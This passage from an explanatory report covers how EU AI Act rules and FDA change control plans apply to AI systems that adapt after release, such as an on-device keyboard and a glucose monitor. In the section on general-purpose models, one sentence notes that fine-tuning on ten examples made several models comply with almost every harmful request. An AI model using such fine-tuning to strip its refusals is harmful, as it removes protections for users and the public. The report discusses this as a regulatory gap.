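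The provider can't assess later versions before they exist, so it has to assess a set of limits instead. CERRE reads the rule as requiring later changes to stay within those limits. Suppose the maker of a hiring tool declares that accuracy will stay above 90% for every age group. An update that lowers accuracy to 88% for applicants over 50 falls outside the limits, even if average accuracy improves.

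Providers have some choice about how wide to make these limits. Wider limits allow more changes later, but the provider then needs evidence that the system would be acceptable anywhere within them.

Article 15 of the 2024 Act also covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate the risk of biased feedback or reduce it as far as possible, and deal with any loops that remain. The imaginary keyboard that learned to prefer "thanks" because it kept suggesting the word had such a loop, although a keyboard isn't normally a high-risk system.

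Article 72 also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime by collecting and analysing data on how well the systems work. The Act defines the purpose of this monitoring as finding out whether a system needs immediate corrective or preventive action.

Even a planned change to one product can cause trouble in another. CERRE describes a hospital in which one system estimates each patient's risk from surgery, and another uses the estimate to set its alarms, with tighter limits for high-risk patients. Suppose the alarm system treats an estimate of 10% or more as high risk, and a planned update to the first system lowers a patient's estimate from 11% to 9%. The new estimate may be more accurate, but the patient now has looser alarm limits, and the alarm system's maker tested those limits with the old estimates. The two systems together now behave differently, even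 though neither has undergone a substantial modification.

### When an adapter makes someone a provider

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. These rules apply to the model whatever people use it for. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original (Orrick, *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs*, 2025).

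An adapter trained on a phone comes nowhere near this. Suppose a model has 3 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens. A phone then trains an adapter on 1 million tokens of its user's text. At six operations per parameter per token, which slightly overestimates the work for an adapter, the phone uses this fraction of the original computing power:

$$\frac{6\times3\times10^9\times10^6}{6\times3\times10^9\times10^{13}}=\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

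The model's size cancels out, so only the amount of text matters. To reach a third, the phone would have to process about 3.3 trillion tokens, which would take 1,900 years at $10^{12}$ useful operations per second.

If 3.3 million phones each processed 1 million tokens and combined their updates into one model, their total computation would reach the threshold. The company coordinating them would then become the provider, if it wasn't already. If each phone instead keeps its own adapter, every adapter is a separate small modification, and it makes little sense to add up their computation.

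The computing power used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the modification affects safety. In the experiments on refusals, training on ten examples made several models comply with almost every harmful request. Orrick also notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a modified model's compliance when the change is too small to make the modifier a new provider.

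The high-risk rules have no computing-power threshold, so even a small adapter could be a substantial modification. This could happen if the adapter made a hiring tool unfair to older applicants, even if training it took a ten-millionth of the computing power used to train the original model.

Laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models, rarely cover on-device training because their thresholds are too high. California's 2025 law covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting later tuning, and many of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The 3-billion-parameter model in the example took $1.8\times10^{23}$ operations, over 500 times less than California's threshold and over 50 times less than the $10^{25}$ operations at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. A large phone maker might come under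 these rules because of its biggest models, but its duties wouldn't extend to a small model that adapts on a phone.

### Change control plans for US medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised AI-enabled medical devices 1,614 times between 1995 and June 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. In 96% of cases, it used the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

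The maker of a medical device normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has provided an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and if it authorises both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without another application.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain, and the FDA's August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts:

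- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should achieve.
- The **modification protocol** explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It sets the pass mark in advance.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If the maker departs from the plan, the FDA can take legal action, including seizing the devices.

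The FDA recommends that a plan cover only a few specific changes that the maker can test. The test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites. The maker compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version, so that small losses in performance can't build up unnoticed.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it detects nearly as many real emergencies as before. After retraining, the maker finds that the model can also predict instability before it begins. The maker can't advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

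*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a plan in use for Fibresolve, a device that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. Its developers retrained a locked model and tested the new version on patients who weren't in the training data. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, and do no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients. The plan repeats arrangement A for an update.

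A plan can also cover automatic updates to the model, known as continuous learning, and local changes that differ between hospitals or patients. The FDA asks makers to state how often the model will change and suggests that they set limits on automatic updates. It says that such devices are more complex and that it will consider the benefits and risks of each one.

The published total of 1,614 authorisations doesn't show how many include a plan, or whether any of the devices learns continuously or separately at each site. The FDA's guidance shows only that a maker can apply for authorisation of such a device. Its example of a ventilator program that adapts to individual hospitals is hypothetical.

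### A keyboard that adapts to its user

Suppose a phone's keyboard trains a small adapter each night on what its owner typed. In the EU, suggesting words isn't one of the listed high-risk purposes, and the keyboard isn't a safety component of a regulated product. The keyboard's maker therefore doesn't need a conformity assessment, and the rules on substantial modification don't apply.

If the keyboard uses a small model built only to predict words, the rules for general-purpose models don't apply either. If it uses a general-purpose language model, that model's developer has duties under the Act, but the nightly adapter doesn't make anyone the provider of a new model. The phone's owner has no duties under the Act, because it exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of professional users.

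The adapted keyboard would become a high-risk system if an employer used it to score employees for promotion, because employment decisions are listed as a high-risk purpose. Someone who turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, so the employer would have to show that the system met the high-risk requirements, even if the employer hadn't changed any of its parameters.

In the United States, the keyboard doesn't need FDA authorisation because it isn't a medical device. Consumer protection and privacy laws may still apply, as they do in the EU, but they don't require the company to test the learning procedure on thousands of simulated users before launch.

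### A glucose monitor that adapts to its patient

Suppose a person with diabetes wears a glucose sensor, and a model warns them when it predicts dangerously low glucose in the next half hour. The model adapts to the patient every week. In the United States, the maker would need authorisation for the device and could apply for a change control plan at the same time.

| Part of the plan | What it could contain |
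|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Once a week, the monitor trains a small adapter on the patient's readings. The adapter can't move a predicted glucose level by more than 10%. |
| Modification protocol | The monitor tests the adapter on the patient's latest readings and on a fixed set of dangerous cases. It rejects an adapter that misses more lows than the original model or the previous version. |
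| Impact assessment | Illness, pregnancy or a new medicine could make old readings misleading. If errors rise, the monitor returns to the original model. |

The maker could then release the weekly updates without applying again. It would need a new application before the monitor could recommend insulin doses, because a wrong dose creates risks that the plan doesn't cover.

The patient's own readings can't provide strong evidence by themselves. Suppose the test includes eight lows, and a new adapter would catch only 80% of lows in the long run. The chance that it catches all eight is

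$$0.8^8\approx17\%$$

The monitor could therefore accept a poor adapter that got a perfect score. So the plan also needs the fixed set of dangerous cases, and the maker should first try the procedure on data from many patients.

The monitor's warnings also distort its training data. Suppose 100 patients are heading for low blood sugar, and the monitor warns 90 of them. If 80 of those eat something in time, only 10 of the 90 warnings come before an actual low. A model that learns from these records will treat the 80 useful warnings as false alarms and may start to warn patients less often. To prevent this, the maker could ask patients to record when they ate after a warning and leave those cases out of the training data.

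In the EU, medical device law already applies to the monitor. If that law requires an outside assessment, the AI Act's high-risk duties, including the one on feedback loops, will apply from 2 August 2028. Under Article 43(4), the maker could describe the weekly updates in advance. Some duties may be lighter, because the amended Act allows limits on them where medical device law gives at least equal protection. The Commission must specify these limits by 2 August 2027.

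### Approving a procedure instead of a model

Plans of this kind make it practical to regulate a device that adapts. If the glucose monitor's maker had to seek new approval for every weekly update, it would probably sell a monitor that never adapted, even if patients' needs changed. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, argues that a lack of well-designed plans could delay improvements to surgical technology.

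The objection is that the regulator approves a procedure without seeing the models it will produce. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the concern that a learning algorithm could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed and become less safe or effective. When a maker applies for a further change, the FDA asks how the current device performs, but it doesn't intend to reassess whether the earlier planned changes were adequate.

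For a device like Fibresolve, the objection has limited force. The FDA may not see the retrained model before its release, but the developers do, and they test it against standards that the FDA has reviewed. They must also keep records that the FDA would otherwise have received in an application. The main risk is that the original standards miss something important or the developers apply them badly.

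The objection is more serious for the glucose monitor, because no person examines a patient's new model before the patient relies on it. The FDA would depend on the maker's earlier tests and on software that accepts or rejects each update. A fault in that software could affect thousands of patients, each with a different model.

US law also requires a competitor that uses the 510(k) route to compare its device with the older device as it was before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, a change that the FDA hasn't reviewed could become the standard for the next company's product.

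Evidence from use after approval could answer part of the objection. The law allows the FDA to require a maker to report when a device doesn't work as its plan intended. For the glucose monitor, the FDA could also ask how many updates the monitors rejected and how many patients went back to the original model. If the monitors rejected 2% of updates in the maker's tests but 20% in patients' homes, the tests probably didn't represent real use.

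### Monitoring when the data stay on the device

Monitoring requires evidence from users, but one reason to train a model on a device is to keep users' data there. The AI Act doesn't remove this conflict. EU data protection law still applies to personal data that companies process to meet their duties under the Act, according to Osborne Clarke's annotated text.

For many purposes, a maker needs only totals across devices. Each glucose monitor could compare its predictions with later readings and report once a month whether it had missed more lows than expected. Noise added to protect privacy would barely affect a count across 100,000 monitors, but it could hide a problem among 40 pregnant patients, who may be the most likely to need a different model.

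Totals also don't help the maker investigate an individual injury, because secure aggregation prevents the maker from tracing a result to one patient. The maker would need to know which adapter the patient's monitor was using and what readings the monitor had received. The monitor could keep this information and send it after an incident if the patient agreed. If the patient refused, or the monitor was lost, the maker might never find the cause.

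Returning to the original model when errors rise protects the patient sooner than a monthly report would, but the maker still needs the totals to see whether the same fault is affecting other people.

Keeping track of versions is harder still. The FDA asks makers how they will track harmful events for different updates, and expects the information that comes with a device to cover site-specific changes. A maker can record one version for each of ten hospitals, but if 100,000 patients each have a model that updates weekly, there could be 5.2 million versions a year. The maker could record which version of the training program each monitor runs and leave the adapters on the monitor, but an investigator would then need access to the monitor to find out what the patient's model had learned.
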